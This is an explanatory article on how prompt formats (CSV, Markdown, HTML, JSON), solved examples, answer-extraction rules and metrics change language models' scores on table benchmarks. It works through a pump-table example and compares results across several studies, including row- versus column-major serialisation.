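# How prompt format and in-context examples change language models' scores on structured data

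## How a table becomes a prompt and a score

A large language model is a program that takes some opening text, the prompt, and predicts what follows as a series of tokens (words or parts of words). People also use these models on structured data, which is data arranged in rows and columns, such as spreadsheets, database tables and patient records. To measure how well a model handles such data, researchers test it on a benchmark, a fixed set of tables and questions with known answers, and report a score.

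To put a two-dimensional table in a prompt, researchers must write it out as a string of text, a step called serialisation. In their survey *Tabular Data Understanding with LLMs*, Wu, Ritter and Xu (2025) warn that this step often loses information about the table's structure, and that many benchmark builders chose their format mainly for convenience. Researchers must also decide how to word the task, whether to include solved examples, and how to extract an answer from the model's output. Each of these choices can change the score even when the model stays the same.

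### One table in five formats

Suppose a water company keeps a record of three pumps, with each pump's name, its running hours and whether it failed within the year. Comma-separated values (CSV) put the column names on the first line and each pump on a line of its own:

```
pump,hours,failed
North,120,no
South,900,yes
East,450,no
```

Markdown, a light markup for formatting plain text, draws the same grid with vertical bars:

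```
| pump | hours | failed |
|---|---|---|
| North | 120 | no |
| South | 900 | yes |
| East | 450 | no |
```

HTML, the language of web pages, wraps every cell in tags:

```
<table>
<tr><th>pump</th><th>hours</th><th>failed</th></tr>
<tr><td>North</td><td>120</td><td>no</td></tr>
<tr><td>South</td><td>900</td><td>yes</td></tr>
<tr><td>East</td><td>450</td><td>no</td></tr>
</table>
```

JSON, which programmers use to pass data between programs, can hold the table as a list of records:

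```
[{"pump": "North", "hours": 120, "failed": "no"},
 {"pump": "South", "hours": 900, "failed": "yes"},
 {"pump": "East", "hours": 450, "failed": "no"}]
```

And the plainest option is a line of "name: value" pairs for each row:

```
pump: North; hours: 120; failed: no
pump: South; hours: 900; failed: yes
pump: East; hours: 450; failed: no
```

In the CSV, the number 450 sits between "East" and "no", and the word "hours" is three lines up. The only link between 450 and "hours" is that both come second on their lines. Markdown works the same way, with bars in place of commas. HTML adds much more text but no stronger link, because the tag around 450 is the same as the tag around "East" and marks only where a cell begins and ends. In the JSON records and the "name: value" lines, "hours" is right beside 450, but it has to be repeated in every row. A table of a thousand rows would contain the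 word a thousand times, and each repetition uses tokens. *TABQAWORLD* (2026), a study of table question answering, found that JSON did slightly better than Markdown and LaTeX (the typesetting language of scientific papers). It suggests that distance is a likely reason, since a header that appears only once becomes harder to connect with the cells as the table grows.

The name of a format settles less than it seems to. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) on Tabular Data*, give a JSON example that labels each row with its number and stores ages as text. *Innovative tokenisation of structured data for LLM training* (2025) lists a column-based JSON too, which for the pumps would begin like this:

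```
{"pump": ["North", "South", "East"], "hours": [120, 900, 450], ...
```

This column-major layout writes the table column by column, while the five versions above are all row-major. Each column name appears once, next to all its values, but the facts about the East pump are split across three lists. JSON allows both layouts, so two papers that report results "with JSON" may have given their models quite different text.

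Gorla and Puduppully (2026), in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, point out that the rows and columns of a table have no natural order, while text always has one. A table with three rows and three columns has six possible row orders and six possible column orders, which makes 36 arrangements. Writing each arrangement in five formats gives 180 different strings containing the same nine facts.

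### Questions about a table, and predictions from a row

Researchers give models two kinds of table tasks. In the first, the answer follows from the table, so a perfect score is possible in principle. For a lookup question, the model finds how many hours the South pump has run (900). For an aggregation question, it calculates the total (1,470). For fact checking, it decides whether the table supports a statement such as "East has run longer than South". A short database query could answer any of these, and Wu and colleagues note that many benchmark builders wrote the query first and then translated it into English.

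The second kind is tabular prediction, where the model has to guess a missing label. For example, it might have to predict whether a fourth pump, West, will fail after running for 700 hours. West's row doesn't contain the answer, so a good guess has to draw on patterns in other pumps' records or on what the model's training text contained about pumps. The prompt usually presents one row at a time, with other rows, if any, as solved examples. *TabLLM* (Hegselmann, Buendia and colleagues, 2023), for instance, describes a person by age, education and capital gains and asks the model whether that person earns more than 50,000 dollars.

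The labels vary too. Of the 165 datasets that Gorla and Puduppully tested, 64 had two possible answers and 55 had a set of categories. In the other 46, the answer was originally a number, such as a share price, and the model had to choose which of four ranges it fell into. No method could reach 100% on many prediction tasks, since one pump may fail while another with an identical record keeps working, so a score of 70% can be excellent on a prediction task but poor on a lookup task.

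### Instructions and solved examples

A model that has had only its first training just continues text, so it may well follow "How many hours has the South pump run?" with another exam question. Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a model to carry out written requests. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) took a Google model with 137 billion parameters and 62 existing text datasets, wrote ten templates per dataset to turn its items into instructions, and trained the model on the mixture. They tested it only on types of task held out of this training. When neither model was given examples, the tuned model beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. The same tuning made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at held-out tasks.

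The terms zero-shot and few-shot come from the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, and a few-shot prompt also contains k solved instances, called in-context examples. These examples do not change the model's weights, the numbers set during training. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with a few dozen. In a test of questions about tables, an example is typically a whole table with a question and its answer, while in a prediction test it is a single row with its label.

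A solved example can show a model both what the task is and what format the answer should have. Brown and colleagues call the zero-shot setting, which provides no examples, "unfairly hard" in some cases. For instance, a request for "a table of world records for the 200m dash" leaves open what the table should include and how it should look. When adding examples raises a score, we cannot tell from the increase alone whether the model had been missing the task or the format.

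In work on tabular prediction, "few-shot" can also refer to fine-tuning a model on labelled rows instead of putting them in the prompt. Hegselmann and colleagues used k labelled rows to change their model's weights, and the prompt for a test row contained no examples. Their model, T0, could accept only 1,024 tokens, about 400 words, yet some of their experiments used 16,384 labelled rows, far more than a prompt could hold. Even specialists can confuse the two meanings, as when Gorla and Puduppully describe this work as prompting frozen models, whose weights don't change. A 4-shot score from a prompt and a 4-shot score from fine-tuning come from different procedures, so comparing them reveals little about either prompt.

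### From the table to the mark

To turn the lookup question about the South pump into a prompt, an evaluator picks a serialisation, such as the CSV above, and writes the instructions "Use the table to answer. Give only the number." The evaluator may also add one solved example with another small table. The model then generates text from the prompt, and its settings determine how it selects each token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, while sampling draws at random among the likely ones, so two runs can differ.

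Suppose the correct answer is 900 and the model writes, "The South pump has run for 900 hours, against 450 for East." Any person would mark this right, but a program needs a rule for finding the answer in the output, which researchers call answer extraction. This output gets full marks if the rule takes the first number, but zero if the rule takes the last number or compares the whole output with "900". A zero is defensible because the model was told to give only the number, but failing to follow that instruction is unrelated to finding a cell in a table.

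Such faults can depend on the table's format. *LTEM* (2026) tested the same tables and questions in six formats, and LaTeX led to far more invalid responses than the others, mostly through formatting and parsing failures. A response that fails in this way gets no credit, even if the model found the right cell.

When there are only a few possible answers, evaluators can also skip the written answer and compare the probabilities that the model assigns to "yes" and "no". Suppose that for the West pump the next token is "yes" with probability 0.20, "no" with 0.05 and "The" with 0.30. Counting only the two permitted answers, "yes" gets 0.20 / 0.25, or 80%. Greedy decoding would start with "The", and the score would depend on the rest of the sentence. Hegselmann and colleagues used probabilities. Gorla and Puduppully listed the permitted answers in the prompt and extracted the answer from greedily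 generated text. Wei and colleagues explain that such a list helps because a model has many ways of saying yes, and each takes some probability away from the exact word "yes".

All of this fits in one line:

```
score = S(M, D; f, o, w, E, g, a, m)
```

M is the model and D is the set of test questions. The evaluator chooses the rest: the format f, the order o of rows and columns, the wording w, the in-context examples E, the generation settings g, the extraction rule a and the metric m. A prompt configuration is one complete choice of f, o, w and E. A published score is a single value of this function. Even for the pump table, 180 strings, three wordings, a choice of zero, one or four examples, and two extraction rules give 3,240 possible scores. Most of these scores may be close together, but only experiments can show how far they spread.

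Published papers often omit some of these choices. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. Among the full-text articles on reasoning models, which can write out their working before they answer, only 21.2% disclosed whether that feature was on. Wei and colleagues disclosed more of these choices than most. They summarized scores across their templates in two ways: the average, which approximates what a typical user would get, and the test score of the template that had done best on separate development questions.

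### Four ways to count

Exact match gives a point when the extracted answer equals the reference answer. If the reference is "900" and four outputs are "900", "900 hours", "900.0" and "450", a literal comparison gives 25%, while one that first converts each output to a number gives 75%. Many evaluators use normalised exact match, which standardises details such as capital letters and spaces before comparing, and the rules for doing so are part of the metric.

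Accuracy on a prediction task should be compared with a baseline. If 90 of 100 pumps never fail, a program that always predicts "no failure" is right 90% of the time. This is the majority-class baseline, and lift is accuracy minus this baseline. A model with 92% accuracy on these pumps has a lift of 2 points, while a model with 70% accuracy on a dataset split evenly between two answers has a lift of 20. Gorla and Puduppully report that Tabula-8B, a 2024 model trained specially on tables, reached 94.9% accuracy on a dataset of strokes where the baseline was also 94.9%, so its lift was zero. On a dataset of Uber trips, its accuracy was 84.5% and the baseline was 93.2%, so its lift was -8.7 points.

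ROC-AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect ranking yields 1. If a model gives failure probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 to two pumps that later failed, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three that kept running, it ranks the failed pump higher in five of the six possible pairs of a failed and a running pump. Its ROC-AUC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83.

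If any probability above 0.5 counts as "yes", three of the same five predictions are correct, for an accuracy of 60%. Always answering "no" would also get 60%, so the lift is zero. The same outputs therefore look fairly good by ROC-AUC and useless by lift. Extraction also affects the score. If the evaluator had kept only the words "yes" and "no", without the probabilities, the ROC-AUC would have dropped from 0.83 to 0.58, because three of the six pairs would have become ties.

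### The elicitation gap

Elicitation means using prompts, tools or further training to draw out what a trained model can do. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as asking the model to break a task into steps, giving it a Python interpreter, and generating several answers and choosing the best. According to the institute, research has found improvements comparable to those from five to twenty times more training compute.

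The elicitation gap is the difference between a reported score and the score that the same model reaches under a better procedure:

```
gap = S(M, better procedure) − S(M, reported procedure)
```

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports a large gap between set-ups in software engineering. With a simple set-up, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs in real programs. The best public set-up known to use the same model reached 62.2%. This gap of about 29 points overstates what better wording alone would do, because the strongest set-ups typically allowed more computation and often had prompts tailored to the benchmark.

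The definition must also require the evaluator to choose the better procedure without looking at the test answers. If twenty prompt configurations each have a true accuracy of 70%, their scores on a 100-question test will each have a standard error of about 4.6 points. If those errors were independent, the best of the twenty would score about 79% on average, 9 points above its true accuracy, purely by chance. Real configurations are tested on the same questions, so the bias is smaller, but it is always upward. Choosing on separate development questions, as Wei and colleagues did with their templates, avoids this bias.

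How much elicitation a test needs depends on its purpose. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, asks evaluators to mark every model's outputs by the same criteria, but how they should prompt the models depends on what they want to learn. An evaluator comparing two prompts should hold the settings constant, but one measuring what a model is capable of has to find conditions that suit it, since a badly suited prompt reveals little about what the model could do with a good one. Gringras and Salahshoor write that without the elicitation behind it, a claim about capability "is really just a claim about a testing configuration". *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) notes that METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, treats its own measurements as lower bounds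 for this reason.

A low score on a table task can understate what the model can do. A zero on the South pump question may mean that the model took its number from East's row, or that it wrote "900 hours" when the marking program accepted only "900". Telling these cases apart requires changing something in the procedure and measuring again, and even that may leave the cause in doubt.

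## The search for a best table format

Sui, Zhou and colleagues (2023) made one of the first systematic comparisons of table formats in *GPT4Table*, published the following year as *Table Meets LLM*. To test whether language models could make out a table's structure, they asked seven kinds of question that need almost no reasoning. They sampled 1,500 Wikipedia tables for each kind and put one solved example in each prompt. Their main model was text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5.

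The table below gives its accuracy in per cent, with the questions reworded for the pump table. "Separators" means plain text with a bar between cells.

| Task | Question | Separators | HTML | HTML, no example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table partition | What are the first and last cells? | 93.0 | 96.7 | 63.0 |
| Cell lookup | In which row and column is "450"? | 39.7 | 44.0 | 9.3 |
| Reverse lookup | What is in row 2, column 1? | 52.0 | 47.3 | 17.3 |
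| Column retrieval | What is the name of column 2? | 60.7 | 63.3 | 50.0 |
| Row retrieval | What are the values in row 2? | 31.0 | 42.0 | 30.0 |
| Size detection | How many rows and columns are there? | 42.0 | 67.0 | 16.7 |
| Merged cells | Which column has a cell that spans several? | 71.3 | 76.7 | 38.0 |
| Average | | 55.7 | 62.4 | 32.0 |

HTML beat separators by 6.76 percentage points on average. More than half of that lead came from size detection, and HTML did worse than separators on reverse lookup. The tags around each row and cell don't seem to explain the lead, because XML also uses tags and the model scored only 43.7% on size detection with it. Sui and colleagues suggest that HTML did better because GPT-3.5 had seen many web pages in training. XML, JSON and Markdown averaged 56.5%, 55.8% and 54.7%, so all the formats except HTML were within two points of each other.

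HTML's lead was smaller in the paper's other tests. It was 3.4 points on GPT-4, which was tested on only 300 questions per task because of the cost. On four established datasets of table questions and fact checks, GPT-3.5 scored between 0.05 and 2.3 points higher with HTML than with separators, or about 1.1 points on average. The 6.76-point lead therefore overstates HTML's advantage on ordinary questions.

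Other choices mattered about as much as the format. Placing the question after the table instead of before it lowered the average score across the five formats by 6.81 points. Partition marks, which separate the parts of the input, had mixed effects. Removing them from the HTML prompts raised the average to 65.4%, the best result in the study, but removing them from the separator prompts lowered the average by about a point. Within HTML, removing the marks raised the cell lookup score by 15 points but lowered the merged-cell detection score by 6.

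Removing the solved example lowered scores far more. The HTML average fell by 30.38 points, and HTML, which had led, now scored 32.0%, slightly below separators (33.2%) and JSON (32.8%). Sui and colleagues conclude that learning a table's structure depends heavily on in-context learning.

Unclear numbering may explain part of the fall. The cell lookup prompt requires row and column indices but doesn't specify whether counting starts at 0 or 1, or whether the header counts as a row. A solved example makes both clear. Without one, a model could find every cell and still score zero because it counted from the wrong starting point. But numbering can't explain the whole fall. Row and column retrieval use the same numbering and fell by only 12 and 13 points, while merged-cell detection fell by 39 points even though its prompt specifies that columns count from 0.

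### Later tests, different winners

Markdown, which had the lowest average on GPT-3.5, scored highest of the four formats that Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared in *TQA-Bench*. They wrote multiple-choice questions about ten databases, each with two to six linked tables, so a model often has to combine facts from several tables. They cut the databases down to four sizes, labelled 8K to 64K tokens, and asked 700 questions at each size.

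Markdown beat both CSV and JSON for every model at every size, but the margins varied. At the 16K size, Qwen2.5-7B scored 50.9% with Markdown and 36.9% with CSV. At 64K, Llama 3.1 8B scored 35.9% with Markdown and 35.7% with CSV. Markdown usually beat HTML too, although Llama scored a point higher with HTML at 32K. Qiu and colleagues write that Markdown is best for most models, but they compared formats on only three models, all from 2024 and with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They then used Markdown for the rest of the benchmark.

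JSON came last for almost every model and size, although it had a slight edge over Markdown in *TABQAWORLD*. At 32K, Llama scored 25.6% with JSON, about what guessing among four options would give. The order of the cells may be one reason. Qiu and colleagues produced all their formats with pandas, a Python library that writes JSON column by column by default. If they kept that default, their JSON differed from their Markdown in cell order as well as punctuation.

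Li, Tian and colleagues (2025) built *LongTableBench* by writing the tables for each of 850 questions in seven formats (Markdown, HTML, JSON, LaTeX, SQL, XML and CSV), which gave 5,950 test items. They tested 52 models on tables of up to 128,000 tokens. They report that only the strongest models maintained their performance as tables grew longer and formats varied, and they don't name a best format. This suggests that models differ in how sensitive they are to format.

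In *TeleTables*, Ezzakri, Piovesan and colleagues (2026) gave 20 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) 500 multiple-choice questions about tables in mobile-network specifications. HTML was again the best single format for most models, though the Llama models did marginally better with Markdown. Pictures of the tables worked much worse. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which accepts images, scored 77.2% with them and 85.6% with HTML. Giving a model the same table in two text formats at once helped some small models (Llama 3.1 8B gained 5.2 points) but hardly helped larger ones.

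Ezzakri and colleagues extracted each table as HTML and converted that to JSON and Markdown, so any structure lost in conversion put those two formats at a disadvantage. When they compared models, they reported each model's score with whichever format or combination had worked best on the same questions, which inflates the scores slightly by chance.

The result in *LTEM* was close to a tie. The paper introduces an extension of Markdown that marks merged cells. It compares this format with five others on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1. The table below shows the five models' average accuracy, in per cent, on 1,089 synthetic tables and 515 real ones from HiTab, a benchmark of tables with several levels of headers. MultiMarkdown is an older extension of Markdown.

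| Format | Synthetic tables | HiTab | HiTab, numbers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| New format | 81.3 | 28.9 | 50.4 |
| HTML | 81.2 | 29.5 | 51.9 |
| Markdown | 81.0 | 28.5 | 51.5 |
| MultiMarkdown | 81.0 | 28.1 | 52.0 |
| CSV | 80.8 | 26.6 | 51.5 |
| LaTeX | 77.7 | 29.2 | 52.7 |

On the synthetic tables, five of the six formats scored within half a point of each other, and LaTeX scored lower. Part of the gap may come from the invalid responses described earlier, which occurred at a rate of 2.67% with LaTeX and 0.11% with HTML. The effect also varied by model. Qwen3-235B did much worse with LaTeX, while Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no significant difference between LaTeX and the new format.

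On HiTab, LaTeX rises from last place to second, and CSV drops to last. HTML leads LaTeX by 0.3 points, or one or two questions out of 515. The scores in the last column come from a more lenient marking rule, which extracts the numbers from each answer and allows a small tolerance. Under that rule, LaTeX comes first and CSV is level with Markdown. So the marking rule can change the ranking of formats even when the models' outputs stay the same.

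The ToRR benchmark, the subject of a later section, also found no format that wins overall.

### Why the winners differ

The tables themselves explain some of the disagreement. Suppose the water company splits each pump's hours by year, with "hours" as a heading above two columns. HTML can mark that heading as two columns wide:

```
<tr><th rowspan="2">pump</th><th colspan="2">hours</th></tr>
<tr><th>2024</th><th>2025</th></tr>
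<tr><td>South</td><td>400</td><td>500</td></tr>
```

CSV has no way of merging cells, so the second half of the heading becomes an empty cell:

```
pump,hours,
,2024,2025
South,400,500
```

A model has to infer that "hours" also applies to 2025, and ordinary Markdown has the same limitation. This limitation fits the results quite well. HTML came first on HiTab and on the telecommunications tables, 28% of which have multi-level headers, while Markdown came first on the databases in *TQA-Bench*, where tables are flat.

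But the effect almost vanishes on the synthetic tables in *LTEM*, which allow a more direct check. On the 342 tables that have merged cells but no nested headers, the models scored 78.7% with Markdown and 79.1% with the new format, which marks every merged cell. Both scores are about 6 points lower than on simple tables with one header row, so merged cells made the questions harder in both formats. These tables average only seven rows and five columns, and a model can perhaps work out where a heading belongs without the marks. That may be harder in larger tables.

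The most common explanation for why a model does better with one format is its training data. Sui and colleagues attribute HTML's success to the web pages in training data, and Ezzakri and colleagues suggest that Llama's training data made it favour Markdown. Models have seen plenty of both formats, so this explanation is a little too flexible, since it could account for either result after the fact.

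The best evidence for an effect of training comes from two models of the same family in *TQA-Bench*, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the second of which had extra training on computer code. At the 8K size, the general model scored 49.9% with Markdown but only 40.6% with CSV. The Coder model scored almost the same with both, 48.0% with Markdown and 47.6% with CSV. This suggests that the general model's low CSV score was due to its training and could be improved.

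However, models don't seem to need to be familiar with a format to read it. In *LTEM*, they did as well with the new format as with HTML on the synthetic tables, although the prompt included only a few lines explaining it. But when three of the models had to write tables from a description, their output matched the reference tables much more closely in HTML (a similarity of 0.913 out of 1) than in the new format (0.720).

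Length limits can also exclude a format from a comparison. Qiu and colleagues set their database sizes by counting Markdown tokens. At the 64K size, databases in HTML averaged 81,600 tokens, and some took more than 128,000, beyond the limit of most of their models, so they dropped HTML at that size. Li and colleagues instead set the size of each table by its longest format, so that every version would fit.

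The input limit may have helped HTML in the 2023 study. GPT-3.5 accepted only about 4,000 tokens, and Sui and colleagues kept a random sample of rows whenever a table was too long. If they counted tokens after converting the table to each format, HTML's longer markup would have left room for fewer rows, which are easier to count. The paper doesn't include enough detail to confirm this, but HTML's advantage was greatest on size detection.

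Finally, formats can only differ on questions that a model sometimes gets wrong. *LTEM* kept a synthetic question only if two small models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Phi-4-mini, both reproduced the reference answer. This removed faulty questions but also most of the hard ones, so the much larger models in the main test had little room to differ. Li and colleagues instead ran three models on their candidate questions and kept only the middle half by difficulty. A test built this way will show larger format effects than an easy one, even with the same models and formats.

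### What the extra tokens buy

Formats differ much more reliably in length than in accuracy. For the same databases at the 8K size, Qiu and colleagues counted 3,730 tokens in CSV, 5,400 in Markdown, 5,750 in JSON and 10,500 in HTML. HTML needs nearly three times as many tokens as CSV because it puts tags around every cell.

To see what this means in practice, take the synthetic tables in *LTEM*, where the average prompt had 612 tokens with HTML and 370 with CSV. Over 10,000 questions:

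```
HTML:  6.12 million tokens,  8,120 correct answers
CSV:   3.70 million tokens,  8,080 correct answers

extra cost per extra correct answer
  = 2,420,000 / 40
  = 60,500 tokens
```

CSV uses an average of 458 tokens per correct answer. Switching to HTML yields 40 more correct answers, but each additional one takes over a hundred times as many tokens. At $2 per million input tokens, each extra correct answer costs about 12 cents, which is worth paying for a question about a patient's dose but not for one about a football score.

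The same calculation gives different results for other datasets and models. On HiTab, HTML scores 2.9 points higher than CSV, and each extra correct answer takes about 18,600 more tokens. Switching Qwen2.5-7B from CSV to Markdown on the 8K databases takes about 18,000 more tokens per extra correct answer. For the sister model trained on code, which scored nearly as well with CSV as with Markdown, the figure is about 390,000.

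*LTEM* divides accuracy by the number of tokens in the prompt, which puts CSV far ahead of HTML. This ratio can mislead, because a format that halved the CSV prompt to 185 tokens and lowered accuracy to 45% would get an even better ratio, though few people would want it. The number of extra tokens needed for each additional correct answer is more useful because it can be compared with the value of that answer or with other uses for the same tokens. In the 2023 study, adding a single solved example raised the HTML score by 30 points, far more than any change of format did.

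A shorter file doesn't always save tokens, either. McMillan (2026), in *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems*, tested 11 models on writing database queries in SQL. To write a correct query, a model needs the database's schema, which describes the tables, their columns and the links between tables. McMillan stored the schema in files, and the models ran as agents that could search the files and read the parts they needed. The files came in four formats: Markdown, JSON, YAML (indented lines of names and values) and TOON, a compact notation designed to save tokens.

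The TOON files were about 25% smaller than the YAML files, but the agents used 38% more tokens with them on average. Each search of a TOON file returned denser text, and some models first tried search patterns from formats they knew better. In the worst case, Claude Haiku 4.5 needed 16 searches for a query that took 3 with YAML. The agents used 60% more tokens with Markdown than with YAML because each search result included the bars and dashes of the Markdown tables. When McMillan put the whole schema in the prompt instead, this extra token use disappeared.

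### Do format effects shrink as models improve?

*TABVERSE* (Ahsan, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared the same tables in HTML, LaTeX and Markdown, both as text and as images, using 700 questions and no solved examples. GPT-5.2 scored 57.4%, 57.3% and 58.0% with the three text formats, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 65.7%, 65.0% and 65.4%. Scores for several open models varied by 4 to 6 points.

The drop in scores from using pictures instead of text was also smaller. GPT-5.2 lost between 2 and 3 points and Gemini 3 Flash did equally well with both, whereas Qwen2.5-VL-72B had lost more than 8 points on the telecommunications tables.

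The next table shows these results beside the earlier ones. The spread is the difference, in percentage points, between a model's scores with its best and worst formats.

| Test | Model | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Sui and colleagues, five formats | GPT-3.5 | 7.7 |
| | GPT-4 | 3.4 |
| Ahsan and colleagues, three text formats | Qwen3-30B | 4.6 |
| | Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.3 |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.7 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 0.7 |
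| McMillan, four schema formats | Llama 4 Maverick | 20.1 |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.2 |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.4 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 1.8 |

Within each test, the strongest models have small spreads across formats. Small models do not always have large ones, however. Qwen3-VL-8B varied by only 1.3 points, so size alone is not enough to predict a model's sensitivity to format.

In the schema test, accuracy averaged over all 11 models was 75.4% with YAML, 74.9% with Markdown and 72.3% with both JSON and TOON. McMillan reports a p-value of 0.484, meaning that differences at least this large would occur about half the time if format had no effect. However, averages can hide differences between models, because YAML was best for five models, Markdown for four and JSON for two.

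Chance may explain some of those preferences. McMillan ran 8,401 trials over 84 combinations of model, format and way of supplying the schema, or about 100 for each. With 100 trials, the score of a model that is right 60% of the time has a standard error of about 5 points. If errors were independent, four equally good formats would differ by about 10 points from best to worst through chance. For a model that is right 85% of the time, the spread would be about 7 points. The models answered the same queries in every format, so chance probably produces smaller spreads than these. Still, much of the spread for four of the five open models, which was between 9.8 and 13.2 points, may be noise. Llama 4 Maverick's spread of 20.1 points is harder to attribute to chance. The best models seem steadier across formats partly because scores fluctuate less as they approach 100%.

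*TABVERSE* may also have this problem, even though its scores of 57% to 66% seem to leave plenty of room for improvement. Ahsan and colleagues used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash to sort the questions by difficulty. Half of the final set consists of questions that the two models together got wrong at least three times out of six when they saw the tables as pictures. Some of these may be impossible in any format, for instance because the marking rule rejects a correct answer in different words. Ahsan and colleagues found signs of this in another model, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, which scored below the 8-billion version under strict marking but recovered much of the loss under a more lenient rule.

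Even so, three quite different tests gave similar results. For the better models of late 2025, the choice among common text formats changed scores by about a point on questions about small tables, and perhaps by a few points when an agent had to search through schema files. The newer models that have since replaced them are unlikely to be more sensitive to format on such easy material. An evaluator who gets a very low score from a strong model on a small table should probably look for a fault in the prompt or the marking before trying another format.

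The effect of format is less certain for long tables. In Qiu and colleagues' tests with Markdown tables, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 95.9% at the 8K size and 97.4% at 64K, so no other format could have improved its score by much. GPT-5.1's score fell from 87.3% to 74.4% over the same range. A better format might help GPT-5.1, but Qiu and colleagues compared formats only on the three small models.

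## One lookup task written by rows and by columns

Most of the format comparisons so far changed the punctuation around the cells but kept the table in row-major order. *Table-GPT* (2023) pointed out that the order may matter too. Many table tasks require reading down a column, and the values in a column can end up far apart once the table becomes text.

In *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026) gave three small models the same tables written by rows and by columns. Each order scored at least 35 points higher than the other on tables whose shape suited it.

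Their task is a simple lookup. For the pump table, the question would be "What is the value in column hours for the row where column pump equals East?", and the answer is 450. The prompts contained no solved examples and told the model to return only the value, without explaining it. In slightly simplified form, the row-major text looks like this:

```
Column order: pump | hours | failed
North | 120 | no
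South | 900 | yes
East | 450 | no
```

And this is the column-major text:

```
Column pump: North | South | East
Column hours: 120 | 900 | 450
Column failed: no | yes | no
```

Neither version numbers the rows.

The test tables had 256 cells each, in five shapes from 64 rows by 4 columns to 4 rows by 64 columns. Every value was unique. Random strings replaced readable names so that a model couldn't use what it already knew about the subject. Ma and colleagues made 300 tables of each shape and wrote each one both by rows and by columns, which made 3,000 prompts per model. They tested Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and Phi-3.5 Mini, all instruction-tuned models from 2024 with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

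The table below shows the column-major score minus the row-major score, in percentage points.

| Model | 64 rows × 4 columns | 16 × 16 | 4 rows × 64 columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | −42.3 | −1.3 | +39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −51.7 | −6.0 | +35.0 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | −54.0 | +17.7 | +59.0 |

Row-major text gave far higher scores than column-major text on the tallest tables and far lower scores on the widest. The 95% confidence intervals are only about ±6 points at these two shapes, so chance can't explain the reversal. Both versions of each table had the same question and answer, so the difference comes from how the table was written.

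For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, Ma and colleagues give the lower score at each extreme, and the differences supply the other:

```
4 rows × 64 columns:   row-major 2.7%,   column-major 2.7 + 39.3 = 42.0%
64 rows × 4 columns:   column-major 6.7%,   row-major 6.7 + 42.3 = 49.0%
```

With row-major text, the model's accuracy fell from 49.0% on the tallest tables to 2.7% on the widest. With column-major text, it rose from 6.7% on the tallest to 42.0% on the widest. Using the better order for each shape gives 49.0% and 42.0%, so most of the apparent weakness on wide tables disappears. Someone building a benchmark with only row-major text would probably have concluded that the model can't read wide tables, while someone using only column-major text would have concluded that tall tables are the problem.

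The row-major score on the widest tables therefore has an elicitation gap of at least 39.3 points. An evaluator could close this gap without seeing the test answers, because the right order for writing out a table depends only on its shape.

### Counting along a line

Ma and colleagues call their explanation relational locality. A correct answer has to be in the same row as "East" and in the column named "hours". When the table is written by rows, each row's values are together in the text and the model has to work out the column from positions; when it is written by columns, each column's values are together and the model has to work out the row.

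With row-major text, a reader could proceed like this:

1. Find "East". The rest of that pump's record is on the same line.
2. Find "hours" in the list of column names. It is second.
3. Take the second value on East's line.

With column-major text, the steps are:

1. Find "hours". All the values in that column follow it on the same line.
2. Find "East" on the pump line. It is third.
3. Take the third value on the hours line.

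Both procedures end with counting along a line, which holds one value per column in row-major text and one per row in column-major text. In a table with 4 rows and 64 columns, the count can run to 64 in row-major text but only to 4 in column-major text. In a table with 64 rows and 4 columns, these limits are reversed. So the models did well when the lines held 4 values and badly when they held 64.

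If this explanation is right, a model should often choose the right line but the wrong position on it. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B did this. On the widest tables in row-major text, 69.0% of its answers came from the right row but only 4.0% from the right column. On the tallest tables in column-major text, 77.0% came from the right column but only 7.0% from the right row. A cell picked at random would be on the right line 25% of the time and in the right position 1.6% of the time, so the model was only a little better than chance at finding the position.

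Answer extraction doesn't explain the low scores either. At least 95% of the outputs contained a value from the table, so the models were mostly returning the wrong cell.

The results for square tables fit this explanation less well. With 16 rows and 16 columns, the count can reach 16 in both versions, and the two Qwen models did about equally well with each. But Phi-3.5 Mini scored 17.7 points higher with column-major text. Only the column-major lines begin with a label, which may have helped Phi more than it helped the Qwen models, though the study didn't test this.

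### An average that hides the reversal

Ma and colleagues also tested a grid of 16 table shapes, with 150 new tables for each. Average accuracy across the grid was 34.0% with row-major text and 36.4% with column-major text. They report a difference of 2.3 points, calculated before rounding, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The order seems to hardly matter if you look only at the averages.

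The better format depended on the table's shape. On tables with 4 rows and 32 columns, column-major text scored 58.0% and row-major text 8.0%. On tables with 32 rows and 4 columns, column-major text scored 21.3% and row-major text 52.0%. Opposite differences like these could cancel out in any comparison that averages over tables of different shapes.

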